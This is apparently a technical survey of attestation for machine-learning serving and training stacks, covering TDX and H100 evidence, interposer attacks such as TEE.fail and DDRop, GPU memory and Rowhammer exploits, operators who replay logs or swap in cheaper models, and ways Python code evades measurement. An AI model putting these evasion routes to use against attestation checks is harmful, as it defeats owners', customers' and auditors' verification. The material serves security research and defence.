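# Runtime attestation of machine learning serving and training stacks: what can be proved, how, and at what cost

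## What launch-time attestation proves about an AI stack

Remote attestation lets someone check the software on a computer they cannot inspect in person. The computer, or *prover*, collects evidence about its software and signs it with a key rooted in its hardware. A remote party, the *verifier*, checks the signature and compares the evidence with what it expected. Confidential computing, which tries to protect data even from the company running the server, depends on remote attestation.

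Several parties to an AI system have reason to want such evidence. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists three who have no grounds to trust each other: the model's owner, who fears that the server's operator will copy the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model); the customer, who sends private data; and the operator, who can't tell whether the software it hosts is harmless. Today they can buy *launch-time attestation*, which is evidence of what a machine or program loaded when it started. *Runtime attestation*, which is evidence of what the program did after that, is still mostly a research subject.

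### The layers of the stack

A request to a hosted language model passes through roughly these layers, and so does one step of a training job.

| Layer | What it does | Who can read its code |
|---|---|---|
| Python program | Receives requests and groups them, or runs the training loop | Its owner |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Turns "multiply these matrices" into calls to library routines | Anyone |
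| Compiler, such as torch.compile, XLA or TensorRT | Merges many operations into one optimized program, the *compiled graph* | Anyone for torch.compile and XLA; TensorRT is partly closed |
| GPU driver | Prepares work for the GPU and manages the device | Anyone for the part inside the operating-system kernel; NVIDIA alone for the part that launches work |
| GPU kernels | Do the arithmetic, as programs running on the GPU itself | Depends on the library |
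| Firmware | Starts, manages and secures the GPU from small processors on the chip | NVIDIA |
| Hardware | Executes all of the above | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD for the CPU |

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, and is distinct from the operating-system kernel, the privileged core of a system like Linux. Some GPU kernels don't exist when the server starts, because frameworks often use *just-in-time (JIT) compilation*, which produces machine code while the program runs. The resulting code can depend on the model, GPU type and input shape.

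### Hashes, signatures and a root of trust

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A *measurement* is a hash of code, data or configuration that a machine records for attestation. Machines usually keep measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. To add a measurement $m$ to a register $R$, the machine computes

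$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The final value depends on every item and on their order, so software that loads late cannot erase the trace of software that loaded early.

The holder of a private key can make a digital signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key, and certificates form chains in which each key signs the next. The chain must end at a *root of trust*, which the verifier accepts without further proof. Here, the root consists of a secret that the manufacturer burns into each chip and boot code that nobody can change afterwards. To stop a prover from reusing old evidence, the verifier supplies a *nonce*, a random number used only once, which the prover must include in the signed message.

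Most current systems apply all this to a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), whose memory the processor protects from the host and whose starting state the processor can attest. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

### One combined attestation, step by step

The security firm CENSUS worked through the whole procedure on Google's cloud, with an Intel TDX machine and NVIDIA H100 GPU. As CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) lays it out, the exchange runs like this:

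1. The client sends a nonce. A server program inside the CVM generates a key pair and a certificate containing that nonce.
2. The CVM requests a report from the TDX module, Intel's trusted firmware for such machines. The server places the nonce and a hash of its certificate in a free 64-byte field of the report.
3. A helper program outside the CVM, the Quoting Enclave, signs the report with an attestation key. The signed version, or *quote*, comes with certificates that lead up to Intel's root.
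4. The client checks the certificates, the signature, the measurements, the nonce and the certificate hash.
5. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate. The server generates another nonce, confirms that the GPU's confidential mode is on and its development mode off, and obtains the GPU's signed report.
6. NVIDIA's attestation service appraises the GPU evidence. The client checks the resulting token against its own policy.
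7. The client uploads the workload.

The certificate hash prevents a relay, in which an operator forwards a genuine quote from an honest machine while the client talks to a different one. The server, not the client, supplies the nonce for the GPU. The client knows that the GPU report is fresh only because it already trusts the code in the CVM, so in this design the GPU evidence can be no better than the CPU evidence.

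The CPU report holds a measurement of the TDX module, a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents (typically its firmware), and four extendable registers for what loads later, such as the operating-system kernel and its startup options. How much of the later software these registers cover depends on how the disk image was built. With dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every disk block against one root hash, they can also cover the Python files and libraries. A verifier also needs to know the correct values. CENSUS matched one of the registers exactly and rebuilt the Quoting Enclave from source to the same hash, but in April 2025 it had no way to rebuild the TDX module, so a verifier had to accept that module's hash without reproducing it.

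The GPU report is narrower. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., MLSys 2026) reconstructs how an H100 produces it. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. At boot, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then certifies that key with the identity key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, plus a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's list of accepted values for those versions and rejects the GPU if any record doesn't match.

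The GPU report covers identity, firmware and configuration. It includes the driver's version but, as CENSUS notes, no proof of the driver's integrity. A tampered driver could interfere with the encryption keys that the CPU and GPU agree on. Only the CPU side can rule this out, by measuring the driver as part of the CVM.

The model arrives encrypted, and a *key broker*, a service outside the server, releases the key that decrypts it only if the attestation evidence passes. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes one such protocol, from the company OPAQUE. The workload requests a single-use challenge from the broker, then sends evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the workload and a transport key. The broker checks signatures, revocation and freshness, then encrypts the model key so that only the attested workload can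 decrypt it.

Attestation normally happens only once, at startup. In a mid-2026 post, NVIDIA called the handshake "typically a one-time startup event" and noted that it adds no delay to individual requests. Running in confidential mode does reduce throughput, but this loss is separate from attestation, which is over before the first request. NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its Blackwell Ultra hardware. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 35% to 63% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200, with the largest loss at the smallest batch size. Much of the overhead is a fixed amount for each piece of work sent to the GPU, so it slows small pieces proportionally more, which probably explains a good part of the gap between the two results.

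### What the evidence leaves out

GPU kernels are the most important omission. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver copies their code into GPU memory when a program sets up its session with the GPU, well after the firmware has booted. At each launch, the driver passes along a small structure with the address of that code. If the program sends a different GPU kernel, none of the 64 records changes. Encryption on the link between CPU and GPU is meant to keep the host from altering the code in transit, but it doesn't record which code was sent. A measured disk image indirectly covers GPU kernels that are in library files at startup, but not those that a JIT compiler produces later.

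Launch-time attestation also doesn't cover weights that load after startup. The key broker helps a little if the owner used authenticated encryption, because an altered file then fails to decrypt, so any file that decrypts is the owner's. But a server that holds the keys to two models can answer with either one, and its hardware evidence looks the same in both cases.

Launch-time attestation also does not cover what people and programs do on the machine afterwards. Many companies run their servers with Kubernetes, a system for managing software across machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM and act as its root user without changing the launch measurement. Their remedy is a module in the guest's operating-system kernel that hashes the machine learning application and withholds keys until the hash matches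 the owner's policy. It is useful to measure the application after launch, but a hash still identifies a program and not its actions, so a correctly measured server with an exploitable bug passes attestation both before and after someone exploits it. NVIDIA likewise excludes vulnerabilities in the application from what its architecture protects.

### What outsiders can inspect

An outsider can only partly confirm that the GPU behaves as NVIDIA describes. Gu and colleagues instrumented the open-source parts of the driver, used a modified encryption library to observe the closed parts from outside, and checked their inferences against NVIDIA's patents. They worked with a single H100 attached to one CVM because their platform did not support multiple GPUs in confidential mode.

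Researchers read the GPU's 16 MB control-register space from the host in confidential mode. Reassuringly, 99.78% of fields returned zero, but another 1,042 still returned values, and most of those have no public documentation. The researchers also found that NVIDIA encrypts the commands between the driver and the GPU's management processor but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plain text. A hostile host can alter this bookkeeping and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands. For evidence about execution, this matters more than a leak would, because such evidence must include the order of commands.

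Gu and colleagues examined six data paths between CPU and GPU, but could not judge how well the one that carries GPU kernels, their arguments and user data is protected. NVIDIA keeps the software for that path closed, and they present their account of its protection as reasoned speculation. This path is the part of the system that runtime attestation would most need to observe, and outsiders know less about it than about any other part.

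### Evidence about execution

*Control-flow attestation* is runtime attestation that reports the branches and calls a program took, so that the verifier can compare them with the ones the program is allowed to take. The prover either logs the jumps or folds them into a running hash, like the registers above. This catches attacks that leave the code intact but run pieces of it in the wrong order. GPU programs are also vulnerable to such attacks. Control-flow attestation may not detect swapped weights, however, because a matrix multiplication routine usually takes the same branches whatever the numbers are.

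*Proof of execution* is evidence that a named operation ran and that nothing else wrote its reported output. Suppose a GPU kernel computes the scores for the next word and stores them in memory, but another program overwrites them before the server reads them. The kernel was approved and took only legitimate branches, but the server read scores the kernel didn't compute. A proof of execution has to bind the code, the completed run and the output location together, and rule out writes by anything else between computation and reporting.

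### Genuine signatures on false reports

All evidence of this sort, launch-time or runtime, depends on the private key staying inside the chip. A signature shows that the key was used, but not whether the chip used it or a person who had extracted it. Help Net Security notes the same limit for OPAQUE's key-release scheme. Anyone with an extracted key can sign any measurements they like, so a more detailed report doesn't help. Receipts for individual responses have the same problem if the same hardware signs them.

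Researchers have extracted attestation keys. In 2025 two teams published WireTap and Battering RAM, attacks that use an *interposer*, a small device between processor and memory, on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Intel acknowledged that both can reach the attestation keys of SGX, its earlier technology for protecting single programs. In October 2025 another attack, TEE.fail, extracted keys from current DDR5 servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The processors' memory encryption is deterministic, so an observer can recognize repeated values. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, then ran AI workloads without protection while still passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation. The attack exploits the dependence of GPU evidence on CPU evidence. There was no sign that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

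In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack that falsifies an attestation report without stealing the key that signs it. An interposer built from about $159 in parts drops selected writes to memory, and the processor cannot tell old encrypted data from new. On Intel TDX, the team used this to replace the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate workload. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. Because no key is stolen, the vendor has no compromised key to revoke. The attacker needs control of the host software and brief, one-time physical access to the machine.

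Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), for the same reason. Both companies responded to DDRop the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. They treat software flaws differently. When researchers at ETH Zurich found a way to forge AMD's attestation reports without physical access, AMD issued firmware updates, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

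People building on these chips assume more protection than the chip makers promise. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for GPU confidential computing in which the adversary may have physical access to the host and may read its memory, and Schambach and colleagues explicitly include memory probing. Intel and AMD don't claim to stop an attacker with an interposer. If the suspected party owns the building, a verifier needs separate assurance about who has had access to the server, in addition to a valid attestation report.

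## Choosing the claim and the adversary

A designer of runtime evidence has to decide what the evidence should prove and who might try to fake it. The second choice is easy to neglect, but evidence that would expose a hacker can be useless if the company that runs the server is the one faking it.

### Five claims

| | Claim | Who asks for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server loaded approved code | Weight owners | Someone exploits a bug in that code later |
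| 2 | The server launched approved GPU kernels | Operators, auditors | A GPU kernel misbehaves while it runs |
| 3 | Those GPU kernels followed permitted paths | Operators of safety-critical machines | The weights are the wrong ones |
| 4 | This output came from this model and this input | Customers, auditors | The model's origin is unknown |
| 5 | These weights came from this data and this training procedure | Auditors, states | Other training runs went unreported |

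Each successive claim is stronger in that it comes closer to what people outside the data center want to know, but the claims aren't strictly nested. A verifier could establish claim 4 by rerunning the request on trusted hardware and still learn nothing about which GPU kernels the server had launched. Conversely, establishing claim 3 provides little evidence for claim 4, because swapping the weights rarely changes the execution path.

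Weight owners can already get claim 1, which is what a key broker checks before it releases the model key.

Customers want claim 4 proved, since they pay for answers from a particular model. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system designed for a client or auditor who wants to know that the provider didn't send a request to a smaller, less capable model. An auditor might also need to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed a safety evaluation (claim 4), or that its developer trained it only on licensed data (claim 5).

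States would need claim 5 to verify an agreement that limited AI training. This is the hardest case, because the party under inspection has strong reasons to cheat and controls the building. The states would also need to know that nobody was training on undeclared machines, which attestation can't show because it covers only the machines that take part in it.

Few outsiders want claims 2 and 3 for their own sake. An honest operator can use them to detect an intrusion, and they can support claim 4.

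### The outsider and the operator

One possible adversary is an outsider who exploits a bug in an honest operator's software, for instance by sending it a malformed input. In this case, the operator wants attestation to detect the attack. The other possible adversary is the operator, who may control the host, the GPU driver and the *recorder*, the program that logs what the server does.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype whose adversary is the outsider. The prototype performs control-flow attestation on programs that span a CPU and a GPU. It trusts the operating system, the GPU driver, the recorder and the CUDA runtime, NVIDIA's library for launching GPU kernels. The operating system measures the CPU program, numbers the launches and secures the channel to the verifier. These assumptions are sensible for the paper's motivating case, a robot whose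 safety monitor stops the motors if the software misbehaves, because the robot's owner has no reason to deceive the monitor.

Now suppose a dishonest operator runs a similar system for paying customers:

1. The operator answers one request with the approved model and saves the log.
2. It answers later requests with a cheaper model.
3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce. The operator's modified operating system attaches the nonce and new launch numbers to the saved log.
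4. The verifier finds only approved GPU kernels, launch settings and paths, because the log describes a real run of the approved model.

The hardware's attestation has to cover the log recorder, and nobody who later gains access to the machine, including administrators, can be allowed to tamper with the recorder. A stronger signature would not help, because the operator changes the log before it is signed.

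Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an adversary who controls everything outside the confidential VM and may also run code inside it by exploiting the workload. The attacks they want to detect could compromise the guest operating system, so instead of relying on it for protection, they put their recorder in the VM's virtual firmware, which the processor measures at launch. They trust the processor and its own firmware, and they exclude physical attacks.

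An outsider can also gain the operator's powers. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes GPUBreach, in which University of Toronto researchers used an unprivileged GPU program to gain root access on the host. They demonstrated it on GDDR6 memory, which is common in client GPUs, whereas large server GPUs mostly use HBM.

Attackers can also get in through a server's management controller, a small computer that lets staff control the machine remotely even when its operating system is off. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, the security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in such devices in 2026. Several let an attacker run code on the host without a password. Evidence that depends on trusting the host's operating system can therefore fail even when the operator is honest.

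### Five attacks on a program that uses a GPU

Lindenmeier and colleagues sort the attacks into five classes.

| Class | What the attacker does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A: CPU hijack | Uses a memory bug to make the CPU program run pieces of its own code in the wrong order | A log of the CPU program's branches |
| B: GPU hijack | Does the same inside a GPU kernel | A log of the GPU kernel's branches |
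| C: Altered GPU kernel | Changes the GPU kernel's code on disk or in the CPU's memory, before the GPU receives it | A hash of the code at launch |
| D: Substituted GPU kernel | Launches a different GPU kernel that is genuine and approved | A rule for which GPU kernels each point in the CPU program may launch |
| E: Altered launch settings | Changes how many threads run, or how the program groups them | A rule for the settings at each of those points |

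Earlier research covers classes A and C. Adding a branch log for the GPU would extend coverage only to class B. In classes D and E, the CPU program takes its normal branches, because it treats GPU code as data to pass along. The GPU also takes permitted branches through genuine code, and only the combination is wrong.

In the robot example, an attacker could replace the obstacle detector with another approved model that reports "no obstacle" for most inputs. A language model service might have two approved versions of a matrix multiplication at different precisions, and an attacker could launch the lower-precision version where the model needs the higher-precision one. Launch settings matter because GPU kernels often use the number of threads to determine how much data each thread handles. With the wrong number, a kernel can skip some data and still finish normally.

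A plain allowlist (the set of measurements that a verifier accepts) catches class C but misses D and E. Claim 2 is therefore much weaker if "approved" means approved anywhere in the program. To rule out D and E, "approved" has to mean approved at this point in the program, with these settings.

The five classes leave out some attacks that matter for AI servers. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data on the GPU and attacks that inject GPU code. They also exclude code that the machine generates while running, which is a large gap for services that rely on JIT compilation.

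### How well GPUs protect their memory

Class B requires a memory bug in a GPU kernel and a GPU that lets an attacker exploit it. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found that NVIDIA GPUs lacked several protections that CPUs have had for years. Earlier studies of GPU designs from before 2017, when NVIDIA made large changes, had concluded that the classic attacks on CPU programs would not work on GPUs.

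CPUs can mark regions of memory as code or data, then block attempts to execute the data or overwrite the code. The GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested blocked neither. They also stored return addresses, which determine where a program continues after a function ends, where a buffer overflow could overwrite them. One thread could access another's private memory.

To test the consequences for AI, the researchers attacked image classifiers by sending them crafted inputs. In one attack, they could write any value into the model's weights. Changing 10% of the first layer's weights reduced a ResNet-18 model's accuracy from 87% to 10%, which is chance level for ten categories. In another attack, they could choose where to write but not the value, and the values written happened to be small and close to the original weights. Changing the same proportion of weights this way left accuracy at 87%.

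Guo and colleagues planted the bug themselves, so their experiment shows what such a bug would allow but not how common such bugs are. They knew of no exploitable memory error in the major machine learning frameworks, although they thought some probably existed. An earlier survey they cite found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU programs.

The hardware may have improved since. Guo and colleagues found that the page tables of a consumer GPU, the RTX 3080, already have a working read-only setting, which the driver could use to protect code. But Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, still judged that GPUs urgently need robust protection. In 2026 Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, wrote that GPU memory has no setting to forbid execution.

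A GPU kernel's hash still matches the code in GPU memory when an attacker reuses existing code, but no longer matches if the attacker overwrites that code after it was hashed.

### Attacks that change the model

An attacker can also leave every program intact and change the weights after the server has measured them. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reduced the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80% this way. They used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows.

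The security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights through a server's data processing unit, a separate chip that helps run the data center. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the attack took less than a minute, and in one test the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack works only if certain security settings are off. NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections can block it and that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry. The result is probably more relevant to badly configured servers than to well-configured ones. Its difference from GPUHammer is still important, because a model that gives a few bad answers may run for months before anyone notices, while the collapse in accuracy that GPUHammer causes is easy to notice.

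Routing is a simpler target. Many services keep several models and choose one for each request. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite work in which attackers manipulated this choice without changing any model or code. A dishonest operator doesn't need an attack, since it can configure the router to send some requests to a cheaper model. If that model is a legitimate product with approved GPU kernels, claims 1 to 3 remain true and only claim 4 fails. Evidence for claim 4 therefore has to identify the weights that the server used for each request.

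### Two example workloads

The cost of evidence depends heavily on the workload, so all later estimates use the same two examples. Both are invented, with round numbers.

The *example service* runs a 70-billion-parameter model on 8 GPUs. It answers one million requests a day with 500 output tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). It performs 50 decoding steps a second, and each step produces one token for every request in progress. We assume each GPU runs 1,500 GPU kernels per step, and we ignore the work of reading prompts.

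| Example service | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output tokens per day | 500 million |
| Requests in progress, on average | about 116 |
| GPU kernel launches per second, all GPUs | 600,000 |
| GPU kernel launches per day, all GPUs | about 52 billion |
| Average time between launches on one GPU | 13.3 microseconds |

Evidence for claim 2 would therefore have to account for 52 billion events a day, while evidence for claim 4, a stronger claim, could consist of one million signed receipts.

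Published profiles suggest that 1,500 launches per step is a reasonable assumption, but only to within a factor of about three. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports 8 to 12 launches per layer and about 323 per step for Llama-3.1-8B. The timings in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) imply about 315 per step for the similar Llama-3-8B. At 8 to 12 launches per layer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 80 layers, would need 640 to 960 per step.

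*TaxBreak* (2026) reports a much higher count, 15,369 launches for ten tokens on the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, or about 4,400 per step when scaled to 80 layers. None of these models ran across 8 GPUs. Splitting each layer across GPUs makes the kernels smaller but doesn't reduce their number, and the GPUs need extra launches to exchange results.

The example also assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. *TaxBreak* counted 9,305 launches per token for OLMoE-1B/7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

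Each step leaves little spare time for recording. In one setup, *TaxBreak* measured about 13.7 microseconds of CPU work for each GPU kernel. At that rate, 1,500 separate launches would take 20.6 milliseconds, slightly more than the 20 milliseconds available for a step. The example service would probably have to use a *CUDA graph*, a saved sequence of launches that the CPU submits all at once. The GPU still runs all 1,500 kernels, but the CPU no longer launches them one by one, so a recorder on the CPU has fewer chances to observe them.

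The *example training run* uses 1,024 GPUs, or 128 servers with 8 GPUs each, for 30 days. Every 30 minutes it saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. This divides the run into 1,440 segments, and a verifier could check each one separately by rerunning it from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next. One segment takes 512 GPU-hours and the whole run takes 737,280, so recomputing 1% of the run would take about 7,400 GPU-hours.

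## Measuring the Python program that drives the GPU

The Python program decides which model answers a request and what work goes to the GPU, so evidence about the lower layers is much less useful if someone has changed the program. Control-flow attestation that records the processor's branches reveals little about the program, because the processor never executes Python directly.

### Why a branch trace mostly describes the interpreter

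CPython, the standard version of Python, compiles source code into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions. Its interpreter, a program written in C, then repeatedly reads the next instruction and jumps to its *handler*, the machine code that carries it out. Python stores the bytecode, along with the constants and names that the instructions refer to, in *code objects* (Chen, Xie and Li, 2026, *Beyond Source*), which the processor treats as data.

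Consider a ten-line server with two models:

```python
from engine import run
LIMIT = 4096
def large(text):
    return run("/models/large", text)
def small(text):
    return run("/models/small", text)
def answer(text):
    if len(text) > LIMIT:
        return None
    return large(text)
```

Suppose a dishonest operator changes the last line to `return small(text)`. The instructions in `answer` stay byte-for-byte the same, because one of them looks up the third name in the list and only the list has changed. The functions `large` and `small` also contain identical instructions, so the interpreter visits the same handlers in the same order in both versions until the call to `run`. In a C program, this edit would have changed the machine code and its hash, but here the machine code belongs to the interpreter, which the operator did not change.

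The two traces would probably differ, for instance because a smaller model has fewer layers to loop over, but the verifier would have no grounds to reject either. The interpreter has to run any valid Python program, so a list of its permitted jumps must allow almost any handler to follow any other. *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016), a survey of methods for blocking forbidden jumps, also notes that a complete map of permitted jumps is hard to build for an interpreted program. A branch trace can still expose an attacker who hijacks the interpreter itself (class A in the previous section).

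### Recovering the program's path

A verifier who also has the bytecode can extract more from the trace. Zuo, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *JPortal*, did this for Java, which also runs on an interpreter but compiles frequently used functions to machine code. They used Intel Processor Trace, a processor feature that logs branches in compressed form. For interpreted code, their method has two steps:

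1. The Java runtime keeps a table of where each handler sits in memory. JPortal matches the jump addresses in the trace to this table and gets a sequence of bytecode instructions.
2. JPortal then searches the program's own control-flow graph for a path that would produce that sequence.

The second step needs the program's bytecode, because the trace contains only the order of the handlers. In the ten-line example, even a perfect reconstruction would give the same instruction sequence for both versions. The verifier would have to learn from another source which names and constants the server had loaded.

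Tracing slowed the test programs by 4% to 16%, and the reconstructed paths were about 80% accurate. Most of the error came from lost data. With a 128 MB buffer per core, the three programs that lost the most data lost 22% to 28% of their traces, and JPortal filled in the missing parts correctly only about half the time. This is good enough for JPortal's purpose as a *profiler*, a tool for finding slow code, but attestation needs a trace without such gaps, because an attacker could try to act during one.

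No published control-flow attestation system seems to exist for Python or any other interpreted or JIT-compiled language. Yadav and Ganapathy show that even for ordinary compiled programs, earlier methods of attesting an execution path don't scale to the whole program.

### How much trace the example service would produce

According to the Linux manual page *perf-intel-pt(1)*, Intel Processor Trace produces hundreds of megabytes of data per second per core, and decoding that data can take two or three orders of magnitude longer than collecting it.

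Suppose the example service runs one Python process per GPU, each process keeps one core busy, and each core produces 200 MB of trace a second.

| Example service, full branch trace | Amount |
|---|---|
| Trace per second, 8 cores | 1.6 GB |
| Trace per day | about 138 TB |
| Trace per request | about 138 MB |
| Cores needed to decode it as fast as it arrives | 800 to 8,000 |

JPortal's results suggest that a similar amount of computing power is needed. It decoded roughly 0.6 to 4 MB of trace per second, so keeping up with this service would take about 400 to 2,500 copies of its test machine.

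*On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, 2024) argues that runtime evidence is effective only if the verifier can analyze it, and that most research has neglected this analysis. Here a verifier could feasibly decode a random sample of the trace, or the few seconds before a suspicious event. It could then check that nobody had hijacked the interpreter, and with the right bytecode it could recover much of the Python program's execution path. It would also have to trust the operating system, which sets up the trace and copies it out of memory.

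A designer could cut the volume with Intel's PTWRITE instruction, which puts a value chosen by the program into the trace. A modified interpreter could turn off branch tracing and write one 8-byte identifier per Python function call. At 100,000 calls a second on each core, the total would be about 550 GB a day, which is still a lot of data for a program that mainly submits the same GPU work over and over.

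### Measuring the code instead of its path

The alternative is to measure each piece of Python code before it runs. This does not record the order of execution, but it produces far less evidence. Five mechanisms can contribute to this measurement.

The dm-verity root hash of a read-only disk image covers all the Python code in the image, including files the server never uses. It does not cover code from any other source, such as a writable directory, the network or a string in memory. The verifier has to trust the processor, the virtual firmware and the guest's operating-system kernel.

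The verifier also needs a reason to accept the hash, which is hard to provide when the code is secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a prototype that checks a Python script for syntax and security flaws automatically inside an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave then produces a quote that commits to the results and the script's hash. A customer could match that hash to the one in a server's evidence without seeing the script. But these checks are a weak audit, and a script that passes them could still call `small`.

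Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs open or execute them, adds the hashes to a list and extends a register with each one. The verifier replays the list to confirm it matches the register. The list shows which files the server used, which the disk image's root hash does not.

Python programs are hard to measure this way. When someone runs `python serve.py`, Linux executes the interpreter but only reads the script. An IMA policy that covers only executed files therefore misses the script, while one that covers every file read also fills the measurement list with entries for data files. IMA depends on the guest kernel and on a policy that nobody can loosen after launch. It cannot detect changes that a program makes to its own code in memory.

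Linux now has a flag, AT_EXECVE_CHECK, that lets an interpreter check whether the system would allow an opened script to be executed, without running it. The kernel documentation page *Executability check* describes two related switches. When the first is on, interpreters should refuse files that fail the check. When the second is on, they should refuse typed commands and code passed on the command line, and accept code piped in from a file only if that file passes. The page recommends turning on both for system services that may run only trusted scripts.

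The check works only if the interpreter cooperates, so the verifier must trust both the interpreter and Linux. It also controls access but may not record anything. According to the commit message in *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*, Linux never calls one of its standard security hooks for these requests, and modules that measure the files must use other hooks. A designer who relies on IMA should therefore test that scripts appear in IMA's measurement list.

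Environment variables are another weakness because a caller can use them to change which programs run. The documentation describes this as acceptable as long as the system has vetted all of those programs. That is reasonable for access control, but for attestation it does not establish which of the vetted programs ran.

**Python's audit hooks.** *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) added two kinds of hook to Python. An *audit hook* is a function that Python calls on certain events, such as importing a module, compiling a string or loading a native library. An *open hook* handles every file that Python opens to execute. A recorder could use both to hash new code and extend a register before the code runs. The open hook is also a sensible place to make the AT_EXECVE_CHECK request. In a mailing-list message on *PEP 578*, Dower (2019) suggested that Python might one day use O_MAYEXEC, an earlier proposal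 of this kind, by default.

Python code can't remove or replace a hook once it has been added, but the hook runs in the same process as the program it monitors, so an attacker could disable it through a memory bug in native code. The damage is limited if the hook extends a hardware-backed register, because the hash of any malicious Python code that has to pass the hook is recorded there before the code can interfere. But an attacker who exploits the memory bug with a malformed request loads no new Python code, so the hook records no hash.

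Calls to functions that are already loaded produce no event. Dower measured almost no slowdown when no hooks were attached, with most benchmarks running between 5% faster and 5% slower. These measurements exclude the overhead of running hooks, which depends on what the hooks do.

**Hashes of bytecode.** A source file's hash doesn't prove which bytecode ran, because Python can load bytecode directly from `.pyc` files. In a sample of about a million packages from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, Chen and colleagues found 28,193 `.pyc` files with no matching source in the same package. In a 2023 PyPI attack, attackers hid their code in a `.pyc` file, which most security scanners would have ignored, according to a researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Attacks on Bytecode Interpreters Conceal Malicious Injection Activity*.

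A modified interpreter could hash each code object as it loads. The hash must include the constants and names, since the instructions in `answer` are the same in the honest and dishonest versions. The interpreter must also compute the hash before the code first runs, because recent versions of CPython rewrite instructions in memory to speed them up. The verifier has to trust the interpreter to do this correctly.

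Other languages have had such systems for years. *SBOM.EXE* (2024) describes two for Java, RIM4J and JMF, in which a server sends the hashes of its classes to the client for comparison. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023) describes a system that hashes a program in WebAssembly, a portable bytecode format, when it loads and includes the hash in the hardware's quote. *WaTZ* (2022) describes a similar system for Arm processors, in which programs ran at roughly half native speed. All of these systems attest the code the server loaded, but not its execution path through that code.

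Chen and colleagues also give a reason to accept only bytecode that a known compiler produced from known source. They fed deliberately corrupted bytecode to CPython and got 1,009 distinct groups of crashes, 261 of which showed signs of memory corruption. They couldn't reproduce any of them from ordinary Python source.

### Ways around the measurements

Python offers many ways to change a program while it runs, and no single mechanism covers them all.

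| Route | How it changes the program | What records it |
|---|---|---|
| `eval` and `exec` | Run code from a string | Audit hooks; bytecode hashes |
| Native extensions | Run machine code inside the Python process | The image or IMA covers the file, but nothing here covers what it does |
| Pickle files | Name functions for Python to call while it loads data | An audit event for each name looked up |
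| Monkey-patching | Replaces a function or method after loading | An audit event for methods of classes; none for functions in a module |
| Environment variables | Change which files Python loads | IMA covers the files; the startup settings need their own measurement |
| Plug-ins | Load because someone installed them | The image, IMA and import events |

People have long shared model weights in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can call any function Python can import, so loading weights from an untrusted file can run a stranger's program. Chantasantitam and colleagues list pickle-based loading among the known sources of runtime vulnerabilities in machine learning libraries. Python's open hook doesn't cover pickle files because Python treats them as data. The audit event for a pickle file gives the name of each function the file refers to but not the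 arguments. Some functions, such as `os.system`, raise their own event, which includes the command, but for a function that raises none, the verifier would learn only its name.

Monkey-patching is the hardest route to cover. Python raises an audit event when code changes a method on a class, but not when it changes a function in a module, as in `engine.run = other_function`. Dower also notes that Python doesn't audit changes to its table of loaded modules.

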